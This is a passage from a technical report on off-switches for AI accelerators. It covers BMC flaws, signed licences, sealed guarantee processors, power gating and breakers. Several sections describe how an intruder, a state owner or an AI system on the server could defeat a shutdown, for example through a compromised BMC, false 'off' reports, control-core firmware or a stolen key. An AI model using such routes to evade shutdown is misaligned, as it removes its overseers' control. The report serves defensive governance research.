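In June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that hackers were exploiting one such weakness, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware (Goodin, 2025, *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*). The flaw had the highest possible severity rating, 10 out of 10.

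In 2026, *Lights Out BMC Research*, by the security company runZero, listed new vulnerabilities in BMC software from eight sources, including Dell, HPE, Supermicro, AMI and the open-source project OpenBMC. runZero presented the work at the Black Hat conference in August, and TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported more than a dozen flaws. runZero is withholding the technical details of each flaw until the makers have had time to respond. In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed the OpenBMC flaws, including critical ones that let an attacker get past the login. NVIDIA is not on runZero's list, but it bases its BlueField BMC software on OpenBMC, so its customers have reason to look for an update.

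Most of these attacks require a network connection to the BMC. Careful operators keep BMCs off the internet, but in July 2026 the security company Lava found 36,872 server-management interfaces exposed to it. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports that 24,650 of them gave scrambled passwords to anyone who asked, and an attacker can try to guess these offline. *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands* (Plumb, 2026) describes all of the more than 36,000 as vulnerable, which overstates the number by about half.

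The flaw behind those leaks dates from 2013 and is in the design of IPMI, a standard protocol for managing servers remotely. NVIDIA's researchers found that the firmware they studied still had it. A manufacturer can't fix the flaw with an ordinary patch and still follow the standard.

Keeping the BMC off the internet does not protect it from the server's own users. Some cloud companies rent out whole physical servers and use a program called Ironic to prepare them for each customer. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic that let a user with permission to set up a server send commands to its BMC. The flaw affects releases before version 37.0.1, which has the fix. The user's rights were supposed to cover only the host. An AI system with legitimate but limited rights on the machine it runs on would be in a similar position.

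### From the BMC to the accelerator board

An intruder who controls the BMC does not automatically control the HMC on the accelerator board. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in NVIDIA's newest systems, the GB200, GB300 and B300. For a time, the flaw let someone with administrator rights on the BMC gain them on the HMC as well. An attacker who did so could run code, alter data or make the system unavailable.

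NVIDIA fixed the flaw in September 2025, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025). Some customers may never have had the flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) lists the affected firmware as version 1.2 for the GB200 but 0.8 for the GB300 and 0.6 for the B300, and labels the GB300 version a development release.

The previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100, had the same kind of flaw. NVD's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes it in the same words for Hopper's eight-GPU boards. NVIDIA fixed that flaw too, according to heise online's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable*. Before the fixes, the boundary between the BMC and the HMC did not stop a BMC administrator in either generation.

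Tenable's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) rates the newer flaw as medium, with a score of 6.7 out of 10, partly because the attacker must already be a BMC administrator. That is a sensible consideration when deciding which patch to install first, but the rating is less reassuring for an off-switch. The owner of smuggled accelerators is already the BMC administrator, and an intruder may become one through flaws like those that NVIDIA and runZero found. However, nobody has published an attack that goes all the way from the network to the accelerator board, and the flaws in question affected different firmware.

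According to Lenovo's server manual for its GB300 system, an update to the HMC's firmware automatically includes updates for the processors and the GPUs. NVIDIA signs the packages, so an intruder who controlled the HMC should not be able to run altered firmware on a GPU, but might be able to block an update. This would matter if a regulator relied on new GPU firmware to install or repair an off-switch, because the HMC would be one of the chips that had to deliver it.

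In 2025 NVIDIA patched a high-risk flaw in its BlueField network processors that let someone with local access to the management interface change the card's configuration without proper authorisation. No attacks had been reported at the time, according to heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities*.

### Intel's Management Engine

Ordinary PCs have long had a similar chip. Since about 2008, Intel has built a small separate processor, the Management Engine, into most of its chipsets, which connect a PC's main processor to its other parts. The Management Engine runs its own firmware, and on many business PCs an IT department can use it to turn on a machine remotely and repair it, even if the operating system no longer works.

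Only some PCs keep the Management Engine running whenever they have electricity, though critics often describe it as always doing so. The PC's maker and administrator choose the power states in which it runs. One standard setting turns it off whenever the PC is asleep or shut down. Another lets it run after shutdown, but on a laptop usually only while the charger is connected. Two PCs with the same chipset can therefore differ in whether the Management Engine runs after shutdown, much as two servers can differ in what happens to a BlueField-3.

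In 2017 Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy, of the security company Positive Technologies, showed that they could run their own code on Intel's Management Engine. They presented the work at Black Hat Europe as a way to hack a turned-off computer. Intel required valid signatures on the engine's firmware, but the researchers exploited a mistake in how the signed firmware handled data. Intel released a fix the same year. A signature check like the one on the DGX B300 also can't stop an attacker from exploiting mistakes in signed firmware.

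### How far the comparison with phones holds

Like the iPhone's Bluetooth chip, a BMC has its own power and firmware and keeps working after the main operating system stops. Neither could run a powerful AI model. After a GB200's BMC has received one firmware package, it doesn't have enough memory left for the next, which is about 120 megabytes in NVIDIA's example. A language model with one billion parameters, tiny by current standards, takes up about 500 megabytes even when heavily compressed.

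The BlueField-3 is a partial exception because its 32 gigabytes of memory could hold a small language model, though the model would run slowly. The GPUs in a DGX B300 together have 72 times as much memory, and a frontier model needs that kind of capacity as well as the GPUs' speed. If a board keeps the BlueField-3 running after the host shuts down, a modest general-purpose computer with a fast network connection would still be on.

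In other respects, the server is the worse case. The iPhone's Bluetooth chip stopped after at most 24 hours, but a BMC runs for as long as the server is plugged in. Starting the host is also one of a BMC's ordinary functions, so malware on a BMC could undo the shutdown. The iPhone research did not show that the Bluetooth chip could start iOS again, though malware on the phone could have revealed its owner's location.

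The evidence of harm is also stronger for servers. Hackers have attacked BMCs in working data centres, while nobody demonstrated malware running on an iPhone that was off. But administrators know that BMCs exist and what they are for, and they can watch a BMC's network traffic or disconnect its cable. An iPhone owner had no comparable way to supervise the Bluetooth chip.

An intruder on a BMC could also steal information. While the host is off, the intruder could probably reach only what the BMC itself stores, such as passwords and logs, because the disks and GPUs normally have no power. Once the BMC has started the host, the intruder might also reach the data on the disks, as NVIDIA's researchers did on their test machine.

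False status reports are harder to rule out. A remote administrator usually relies on a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) to tell whether the server is off, and someone who controls the BMC's firmware could make it report "off" while the GPUs were running. NVIDIA's researchers do not describe a test of this, but they warn that a compromised BMC can be difficult or impossible to detect. Hiding the power use would be much harder, since a DGX B300 can draw 14.5 kilowatts when working.

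## Off-switches that depend on firmware or a separate security processor

Whoever controls a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can restart the server after a shutdown, but this would achieve little if the accelerators could not compute without fresh permission. Under a proposal called offline licensing, each accelerator would check a signed licence without a network connection and stop computing when the licence expired.

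Researchers at two American think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, proposed the idea in January 2024. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) then presented a minimal design that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update, even to accelerators it has already sold.

### How a licence starts and stops an accelerator

The design has five steps:

1. The owner sends the regulator the identification numbers of the accelerators, by email or through a website.
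2. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence for each accelerator with its private key. The licence is a small file that contains the accelerator's number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.
3. When the accelerator starts, secure boot checks the firmware's signature. The firmware then looks for a licence with the right accelerator number, a licence number higher than any it has used, a sensible allowance and a valid signature from the regulator.
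4. The firmware records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the accelerator works.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the accelerator halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At two billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of a current GPU, it would last less than six days:

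10¹⁵ cycles ÷ (2 × 10⁹ cycles per second) = 500,000 seconds ≈ 5.8 days

The regulator stops the accelerators by signing no more licences. The delay depends on how many licences the owners already hold, and an owner who expects a halt could save some up. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only to accelerators that attest to having used their old ones.

As in Petrie's 2025 design, any unused allowance disappears when the accelerator loses power, which inconveniences honest owners. A halted accelerator stays partly on because its firmware has to keep running to check for the next licence.

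### What the accelerator needs before licensing can work

The design relies on three security features in the hardware, and an owner could get around the licence if any of them were missing.

| Feature | What it does | What an owner could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification | Rejects firmware that the chipmaker has not signed | Run firmware that never asks for a licence |
| Rollback protection | Rejects signed firmware older than a minimum version | Return to an official version from before licensing |
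| Secure non-volatile memory | Keeps records that the owner cannot rewrite, even without power | Reuse one licence indefinitely, or use it on thousands of accelerators |

Only the secure memory has a substitute. Each time it starts, an accelerator without secure memory could create a request containing a nonce, a random number used once, for the regulator to sign. An old reply would not match the new number. But the accelerator would need a reply from the regulator at every start.

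Secure memory may also be scarce. Petrie suggests recording used licences in one-way fuses, which a chip can set but not reset, and guesses that an accelerator may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence took one fuse, an accelerator with 50 spare fuses and a five-year working life would need licences lasting more than 36 days, so a regulator might have to wait over a month for it to stop.

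The evidence that existing accelerators have these features comes from NVIDIA's product brief for the H100. The brief describes a component called the CEC, which authenticates the GPU's firmware before the GPU can start and includes rollback protection. Petrie infers that the H100 has all three features, because rollback protection needs somewhere secure to store the minimum version number. The inference is reasonable, but it is based on a product description rather than a test.

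This off-switch works in an H100 only if the CEC checks signatures correctly, the GPU's firmware counts accurately and the secure memory keeps its record. It does not rely on the management controller (BMC), since a compromised BMC can only withhold licences. A compromised BMC matters more when the chipmaker introduces the scheme, because it might block the update that installs the off-switch. Petrie therefore wants accelerators to attest that they have installed the update and raised their minimum version.

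The off-switch also depends on the regulator and the chipmaker keeping their private keys secure. Anyone who steals the regulator's key can make licences, and the chipmaker's key can be used to sign firmware that ignores licences. Petrie suggests that several regulators sign each licence, which would help only against the theft of a regulator's key.

Petrie estimated that a chipmaker could have a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. More than two years later, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* describes hardware enforcement as still largely limited to policy proposals.

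### RAND's licence, which slows the accelerator

Under the scheme in RAND's report, by Kulp and colleagues, an accelerator drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires, instead of halting. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides any such scheme into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The meter could count energy, arithmetic operations or data sent to memory instead of clock cycles. The throttle could restrict all of the chip's capabilities or only one, such as memory transfers.

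A training run that takes 30 days at full speed would take more than eight years on the same accelerators at 1% speed. The fallback is less suitable for stopping an AI system that is already running, because the system could continue at a hundredth of its speed and use any other accelerators it could reach.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, RAND compared its scheme with Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock features of Intel's Xeon server processors. Intel's product is good evidence that a chipmaker can sell hardware controlled by digital permissions, but weaker evidence that those permissions would withstand a determined attack. A secret AI project that defeated RAND's scheme would get back 99% of every accelerator it owns, which is a stronger incentive than an Intel customer has to unlock a feature without paying. O'Gara and colleagues similarly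 argue that engineers designed existing security components for different threats and have to test them again for this one.

The throttle depends on the same trusted components as a full shutdown. An owner who can replace the firmware that imposes the 1% limit can remove the limit.

### Why the iPhone attack does not carry over directly

The Bluetooth chip that Classen and colleagues studied accepted altered firmware because it did not check signatures. An accelerator with the same flaw could not enforce a licence. Petrie's design requires signature checking, so such an accelerator would not qualify. Their iPhone study is a good reason to insist on that requirement, but it is not evidence that Petrie's design fails when the requirement is met.

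Licences also resist the other iPhone attack, which would alter settings instead of firmware. The regulator signs each licence, so a compromised operating system cannot raise the allowance without invalidating the licence.

Signed firmware can still contain mistakes, and Petrie warns that a single flawed release could defeat the licence. An accelerator that has not raised its minimum firmware version can keep running the flawed release indefinitely, and an owner who wants to escape the licence has no reason to install the fix.

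The iPhone's owner was the victim of the attack, whereas the owner of smuggled accelerators is the attacker and can take them to a laboratory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that physical interference can make some chips accept firmware that they should reject. Petrie concedes that firmware licensing is vulnerable to physical attacks, and relies on these being expensive and hard to repeat across thousands of accelerators.

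An outside intruder or an AI system running on the server would instead need one of the signing keys or a flaw in the firmware. Firmware licensing therefore protects better against them than against a well-funded owner.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Firmware licensing requires everyone to trust code that runs on the chipmaker's proprietary hardware, which rival governments may be unwilling to do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called flexHEG, which uses a separate guarantee processor with a published design that every party could inspect. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the report.

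All data and instructions that enter or leave the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor, which can block, encrypt or sign them. It can also observe some of what happens inside the accelerator. Guarantee processors on many accelerators could together add up the computation used to train a model and stop the training run if the total exceeds an agreed limit.

The system becomes an off-switch if the guarantee processor requires a current licence for any use of the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues suggest that, even without licences, the processor should block any accelerator that goes too long, for example three months, without a firmware update. To limit the power this gives whoever signs the updates, they consider a permanent minimum that would always allow small groups of accelerators to work, but nobody could force owners to fix a mistake in that minimum.

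This design requires trusting the guarantee processor and the enclosure that stops an owner from wiring around it. The accelerator and the BMC do not have to be trusted. Petrie and Aarne treat the accelerator as a black box because it can receive only what the guarantee processor lets through.

Petrie and Aarne also consider saving time by giving the job to chips that servers already have. One candidate is the plug-in module that does a BMC's work in some servers. It would be easy to replace, but the accelerator's main data does not pass through it, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. They prefer the network card, which carries the traffic between servers. But GPUs in the same server exchange data over direct links, so a card that blocked all traffic could break up a large training run without necessarily stopping the GPUs in any one server.

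The enclosure holds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. Sensors monitor the enclosure, for example by measuring the electrical resistance of a fine mesh in its walls. If someone breaks in, the system erases the secrets on both chips, including the private key used to sign their reports. It can also permanently disable the accelerator, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses.

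Petrie and colleagues keep the sensors and the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely. Otherwise an intruder who took over the guarantee processors in a data centre might be able to destroy every accelerator in it.

Similar enclosures already protect small cryptographic processors. Petrie and Aarne count four devices on sale with the highest rating under the US government's standard, and nobody has publicly broken any of them. An accelerator is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure must let out without giving attackers a way in. In August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that states probably could, at an unknown cost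 per device.

### How close the guarantee processor is to working

Petrie and colleagues are confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but expect early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, rated the components between 2 and 6 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, where level 2 is only a concept and level 6 is a prototype that works in realistic conditions. The memo's target was to have convincing prototypes of the whole system by the end of 2025.

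In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed flexHEG as needing research and development, its category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. A simpler prototype exists that monitors an accelerator's power use, but it does not control everything that goes in and out of the accelerator.

Petrie and Aarne divide the remaining work into four projects, and their lowest estimates add up to about 42 person-years. If the parts fit existing servers easily, they think deployment could take two to four years. If chipmakers have to build the guarantee processor into new accelerators, they expect it will be 3.7 to 7.9 years before those accelerators replace the older ones in frontier AI development. Until then, a developer could train a frontier model on older accelerators without a guarantee processor.

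### Detecting tampering when the power is off

If an accelerator's tamper sensors depend on mains power, an owner can disable them by unplugging the accelerator before opening its enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues list this among the weaknesses that researchers still have to address.

A battery can keep the sensors working. In the 2024 design by Petrie and colleagues, it also powers the clock and preserves the secret keys, and a battery failure triggers the tamper response. The memo of the same month describes a similar fail-safe, in which a powered circuit holds back the self-destruct mechanism and a loss of power sets it off. It also suggests supplying power to accelerators during shipping.

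An accelerator with this protection is never completely off, even in a box in a warehouse, because its off-switch depends on another component that always has power. That component would be much less useful to an intruder than a BMC, since it doesn't need a network connection or the ability to start the accelerator. The greater danger is that it acts when it should not. A flat battery could destroy a working accelerator. If each accelerator also had a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm on any day, a cluster of 100,000 would lose about ten a day.

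Another kind of enclosure needs no battery. It uses a physically unclonable function, a circuit that computes a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences, in this case in the enclosure itself. Opening the enclosure permanently changes those differences, so nothing has to run until the next start, when the circuit computes the wrong key and cannot decrypt the data that the accelerator needs.

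Petrie and Aarne note that computing the key may take seconds, too slow to catch some attacks on a running accelerator, so the enclosure would still need active sensors while the power is on. They also note that losing the key disables the accelerator only if the owner cannot get the encrypted data elsewhere. If that data is firmware that every accelerator shares, one leaked copy could unlock all of them.

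### One well-protected processor or a single point of failure

A small processor with one job is easier to inspect and enclose than a whole accelerator. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a single guarantee processor is also a single point of failure. The main alternative is Petrie's 2025 design, which distributes thousands of security blocks across the accelerator. Each is a small circuit that halts the logic it controls when its licence runs out. That design gives up the protection of a single sealed boundary.

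The 2017 attack on Intel's Management Engine shows a risk of the single-processor approach. Petrie and Aarne, who mention the engine as a related processor, hope to reduce that risk by publishing the design so that outsiders can look for mistakes before an attacker finds them.

They also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and decide by majority vote. Suppose that each processor has a 10% chance of containing a manufacturer's backdoor, and that the chances are independent. The probability that at least two of the three are compromised is then:

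3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

Voting would therefore reduce the risk from a dishonest manufacturer by more than two-thirds, but it would not protect against a mistake in the shared instructions, because the mistake would affect all three processors in the same way.

The case for a single guarantee processor is strongest when the adversary is an outside intruder or an AI system, since neither can open the enclosure and a simple processor has few flaws for them to exploit. The case is weaker when the adversary is a state that owns thousands of identical accelerators. The state can destroy many of them while learning to open one, and could then use the same method on the rest. Putting several accelerators in each enclosure would make this easier still, because each successful break-in would free every accelerator inside from the processor's control.

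Even a perfect guarantee processor would obey a licence signed with a stolen key. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) identifies the signing key as the source of authority over the accelerator. It combines signed licences with a limit that no licence can exceed, enforced on the accelerator itself. A thief with the key could then authorise computation only up to that limit. But the limit would have to be high enough for the accelerator's legitimate work, so the thief could still do a great deal with the accelerator.

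## Isolating always-on chips and cutting power

Licences and guarantee processors stop an accelerator by withholding permission to run. Engineers can also cut power to one region of a chip, the whole accelerator or the entire server. If a small chip has to stay on, they can limit what an intruder could do with it.

### How a chip turns off part of itself

To make a region of a chip switchable, a designer places rows of transistors between the chip's main supply and the region's own power wires to act as a power switch. When the transistors stop conducting, the voltage in the region drains away and its circuits stop. Some current still leaks through, but far too little to compute with. When the region starts again, the transistors turn on in stages, because thousands of circuits charging at once would pull down the voltage of neighbouring circuits.

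When a region loses power, its output wires drift to voltages that are neither a clear 0 nor a clear 1, and a live circuit that reads them may misbehave or waste current. Designers therefore add isolation cells, often single logic gates, that hold these wires at a fixed value until the region works again.

Cutting power to a region does not necessarily erase its state, because some of its registers may be retention registers. Part of a retention register stays on a live supply and saves the register's value, so a processor can continue where it stopped.

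In Petrie's 2025 design, the accelerator's licence allowance resets to zero at every start. This would fail if the allowance were stored in the wrong kind of retention register. Ong, Méloux and colleagues, in *Introduction of IEEE 1801-2024 (UPF4.0) improvements for the specification and verification*, distinguish three kinds by how they respond to a reset. The first loses its saved value, the second ignores the reset, and the third shows the reset value while the reset signal lasts and then returns to the saved one. The second and third kinds would preserve an old allowance through a reset.

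### The controller that gives the order

A controller signals the power switch, the isolation cells and the retention registers, so it must stay powered when the region is off. OpenTitan is an unusually open example because the project publishes the complete design of a root-of-trust chip.

OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes a controller with two parts. The slow part runs on a slow clock that never stops, and it operates the power switch and the isolation cells. The fast part runs on the chip's normal clock. When software requests low power, the fast part stops most of the clocks, then checks that the request still stands and that no write to permanent memory is in progress. If either check fails, the chip resumes normal operation. Otherwise the slow part takes over.

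Software writes settings beforehand that determine what the slow part turns off. In deep sleep, only the always-on digital regions keep power, while in normal sleep all digital regions keep power and only the fast clocks stop. The slow part then waits for a wake signal or a reset. An always-on timer can trigger the reset when it runs out. An off-switch built on such a controller would depend on the software that writes the settings and on everything that can wake the chip.

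The OpenTitan controller's response to tampering with its state registers would suit an off-switch better. Few of the possible bit patterns in these registers are valid, so an attacker who disturbs them may well produce an invalid one. If this happens in the slow part, that part cuts power to everything it controls, and the chip stays unresponsive until someone toggles its power or resets it from outside.

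In larger chips, the controller often runs its own firmware. Arm's *New PCK-600 for efficient and rapid integration of SoC power management infrastructure* describes a typical arrangement in which each switchable region has its own hardware unit, and the firmware of a small system control processor manages all of these units. Vasut (2026) explains in *ARM SCP firmware porting* that this arrangement is used because a chip with several kinds of processor cannot rely on all of them to use shared resources correctly. The other processors must request a clock, for example, from the control processor and cannot set it themselves.

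An AI system that had taken over the operating system would therefore have to go through the control processor to restore power to a region. It might not need to compromise the processor, which is designed to change power states on request. Arm says its firmware also responds to timers, debugging tools and wake requests from the always-on region.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to ship a billion of RISC-V cores in 2024* reports that each NVIDIA GPU has 10 to 40 small control cores, which handle power management and security among other jobs. If an off-switch relied on one of these cores to turn off the regions that do AI computation, someone who could change the core's firmware could make it leave those regions on, or turn them off and restore the power a minute later.

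The small licence-checking circuits in Petrie's 2025 design avoid this dependence by halting the accelerator's logic directly. Cutting the GPU's power from outside also avoids it, because all the cores inside lose power together. But in a server, the command to cut power usually goes through the BMC, so the off-switch depends on the BMC instead.

### What designers check before manufacture

Chip designers describe a circuit's power supply separately from its function. Semiconductor Engineering's *An Inside Look At UPF 4.0* explains that this lets engineers write the functional description without including voltages. A second description, called the power intent, records which regions can turn off, which supplies feed them, which wires need isolation and which registers keep their contents. Its standard format is IEEE 1801, whose current edition dates from March 2024.

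Design software uses the power intent first to check the chip and then to add the necessary cells. In a simulation, the software treats the contents of an unpowered region as unknown, so a live circuit that relies on them produces a visible error. Other tools search the whole design for faults, such as a wire that leaves a switchable region without passing through an isolation cell. They can find faults that no simulated test triggered.

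An inspector who wanted to know whether a region of a chip could lose power would need to read the power intent of the whole chip, not just of one block. Ong and colleagues give an example of a block with an always-on region and a switchable region, used twice in a larger chip. In one copy, the designers connect both regions to the chip's always-on supply, so the "switchable" region never turns off. The other copy works as the block's own description suggests.

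OpenTitan publishes its tests as well as its design. One test in the *pwrmgr testplan* simulates a glitch in the main supply and checks that the chip resets. Another sends a wake signal and a reset at almost the same moment and checks that the controller handles them one at a time. The *PWRMGR DV document* adds a check that the clocks match software's settings when the chip enters low power. The controller passes this check even if it leaves a clock running, as long as software told it to. That is correct for an ordinary chip, but an off-switch would need a stricter test, which checks that the region loses power whatever software has requested.

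According to the standard's summary from IEEE (2024), the method verifies a design "in the context of a given power-management architecture". The check can establish that a region turns off when the controller signals it to. It doesn't verify that the right party controls the controller, because that depends on the architecture, which is an input to the check.

Even if a chip's design has been verified, the manufactured chip may differ from it, either because of a defect or because someone altered the design on its way to the factory. Manufacturers test finished chips, for instance by measuring the current they draw at rest, which can reveal a region that fails to turn off. But these tests are designed to catch accidental faults, and could miss a deliberate change that stayed dormant during testing.

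Two chips with the same design can also behave differently because of their settings. OpenTitan's controller checks the chip's read-only start-up code after every reset and prevents it from running if the check fails. In certain test states, meant for manufacture and repair, the chip runs the code even if the check fails. A check on a chip's circuits also doesn't cover firmware loaded after manufacture, so makers need other ways to protect it.

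### Firmware that can repair itself

The main American guidance on protecting firmware is a NIST document that Regenscheid drafted in 2017 and NIST released in final form in May 2018. Regenscheid organises it around protection, detection and recovery, meaning that a device should accept only authentic updates, detect unauthorised changes to its firmware or important settings, and restore them to a good state. The draft's list of devices that need this includes graphics processors and service processors, such as BMCs.

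A chip with only secure boot refuses to run corrupted firmware and may then be unusable until somebody repairs it. A chip that can also recover replaces the firmware and keeps running, which removes a foothold that an outside intruder might otherwise have kept for years. But the guidance is meant to keep machines working, and a BMC that follows it will be available more reliably and will still carry out an administrator's valid command to start the server.

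Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into processors, GPUs and storage drives. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded it in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog. The first version could identify a chip and measure its firmware. Version 2.1 is a complete security subsystem with secure boot and recovery.

The Caliptra subsystem contains 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of which handle cryptography and keys. Its small size makes thorough checking more feasible. Bryankel writes that outside firms use mathematical methods to verify properties of each release, and that the project publishes its tests and results. Microsoft commissioned an earlier security review of version 0.9, which NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) describes.

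Caliptra can also start a device whose firmware arrives over a link from elsewhere in the machine. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by the organisation that hosts the project, calls this streaming boot. The signature check should stop the sender from substituting altered firmware, but a compromised sender could withhold the firmware. That failure is tolerable for an off-switch, since an accelerator without firmware does not compute.

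Caliptra is another small processor with its own firmware. According to the CHIPS Alliance specification, it mostly sits idle after start-up until it receives a request. Adding it to an accelerator gives the job of checking the other processors to one that is easier to inspect, but it does not reduce the number of processors that someone has to trust.

### Which accelerators and servers use these defences

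Signed firmware is common in current accelerators. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a dedicated security processor in recent NVIDIA GPUs first completes its own secure boot. The host driver then sends it the location and signatures of the next piece of firmware, and the GPU starts that firmware only if the security processor accepts it. AMD (2026) lists secure boot as a feature of its MI400 accelerators, which it launched in July.

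It is harder to establish which products contain the open designs. CHIPS Alliance says Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* (2024) gave 2026 as the expected date for the first chips with Caliptra to reach the market. AMD's announcement of the MI400 does not mention Caliptra. Axiado, which makes a control chip for servers, says its product includes Caliptra, so the design may reach the management hardware of some servers as well as their main processors.

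NVIDIA helped found Caliptra and appears to be still involved. CHIPS Alliance (2026) named it among the companies providing speakers for sessions related to Caliptra and a sister project at an industry summit planned for October 2026. This does not show that any NVIDIA accelerator on sale uses the design.

OpenTitan has a clearer product record, though not yet in AI servers. The Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site that cites Google's Open Source Blog, reports that the chip now ships in two Dell Chromebooks and that Google planned to use it in its own data centres later in 2026. Its use in Chromebooks is good evidence that a manufacturer can build the published design in quantity, but not evidence about any particular accelerator.

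### Separate networks and fewer connections

NVIDIA advises data centres to put BMCs on isolated management networks and never to expose them to the internet. This blocks many of the attacks on BMCs with little loss of function, because administrators can still monitor and repair machines remotely as long as they can reach the separate network. NVIDIA also recommends watching for unexpected logins and changes to firmware or settings.

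The isolation works only if the machines connected to both networks, such as a rack's head node, are secure. A server's operating system may also have a direct channel to its BMC that bypasses the management network. Isolating the network doesn't stop an owner who wants to defeat the off-switch, because the owner runs the network.

Removing a function is safer than hiding it behind a setting. NVIDIA's researchers found a hidden setting in the BMC firmware they studied and used it to turn on a file-download feature that was normally unavailable. The BMC also had a direct connection to the memory that holds the host's start-up settings, which let them disable secure boot. If the manufacturer had left out the feature and the connection, an intruder on the BMC would have had fewer means of attack, but administrators would have lost a way to repair a server that no longer starts.

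A missing connection can also guarantee that a chip stops. In the Supermicro server without separate power control for the BlueField-3's slot, no change to the card's firmware can keep the card fully running after shutdown. This limited the customer who asked about it, but it helps someone who wants fewer active chips. Classen and colleagues found the opposite in iPhones, where the wiring lets some chips keep running after shutdown.

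### Switches that software cannot reach

Apple's MacBooks have a circuit that disconnects the microphone when the lid is closed, which shows that a large manufacturer can build a switch that software cannot override. The circuit does not disconnect the camera, because the closed lid already blocks its view. The owner still has to trust Apple's circuit, which is hidden inside the case, but not any program.

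A few phones go further and give the owner physical switches. Purism's Librem 5 has one for the cellular modem, another for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and a third for the cameras and microphone. Malware cannot use a radio that is switched off, but the rest of the phone keeps running, so the malware could save information and send it after the owner turns the radio back on.

In a data centre, opening a breaker or unplugging the cord cuts power to the BMC as well as the accelerators, so neither malware on the BMC nor a forged command can start the server again. The breaker has to be between the server and any backup battery or generator, or the machines will keep running. A padlock on the breaker, which electricians already use to protect people working on a circuit, makes it harder for someone to restore the power early.

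The table compares these measures with the three things that "off" can mean for a server.

| Measure | No part has power | No part runs code | No accelerator does AI computation | Cost in remote repair and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, recoverable firmware | No | No | No | Little |
| Separate management network | No | No | No | Administrators need access to that network |
| Controller turns off the accelerator's computing regions | No | No | Yes, until the controller restores power | None |
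| Switch for one part, such as a microphone or radio | Only that part | Only that part | No | That part is unavailable until someone moves the switch |
| Open breaker or unplugged server | Yes, apart from a coin cell | Yes | Yes, until someone restores power | Both stop completely |

Without the BMC, administrators lose its reports on temperatures, power use and fan speeds, and can no longer use it to repair machines in places that are hard to reach. Once the server has no power, someone has to visit it to turn it back on, and it cannot send a signed report that its accelerators have stopped.

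Unplugging is also slow on a large scale. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs in servers like the DGX B300, with eight GPUs and twelve power cords each, has:

(10,000 ÷ 8) × 12 = 15,000 cords

Breakers are more practical because one breaker can serve many cords. Some data centres use power strips whose outlets an operator can turn off over a network instead of in person. But such a strip has its own controller and firmware, and anyone who takes over the controller can turn the outlets back on.

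Disconnecting only some of the power cords could preserve some monitoring. A DGX B300 needs at least three working power supplies to start but fewer to run its BMC, so an operator could unplug ten of the twelve cords. The accelerators should then stay off while the BMC continues to report on the server, and someone would have to reconnect cords in person to start them. If firmware enforces the three-supply minimum, however, an intruder might be able to change it. A physical switch in the GPUs' own supply line would avoid that weakness.

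## Checking from outside that an accelerator has stopped

Someone who unplugs a server can see that it is off, but a regulator in another country has to rely on a report from the machine or measure something the owner can't easily hide, such as the server's electricity use. Current AI accelerators can sign reports about their own firmware, but only while they have power.

### How an NVIDIA GPU attests to its firmware

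NVIDIA developed attestation for its GPUs as part of confidential computing, which lets customers process private data on a rented machine without the cloud company being able to read it. Customers can check the GPU before they send it anything. Much of the system is undocumented, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works on an H100, partly by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the GPU. In simplified form, it has six steps:

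1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key into the GPU. Every GPU has a different key, and nobody can change it afterwards. NVIDIA also signs a certificate that identifies the GPU as genuine.
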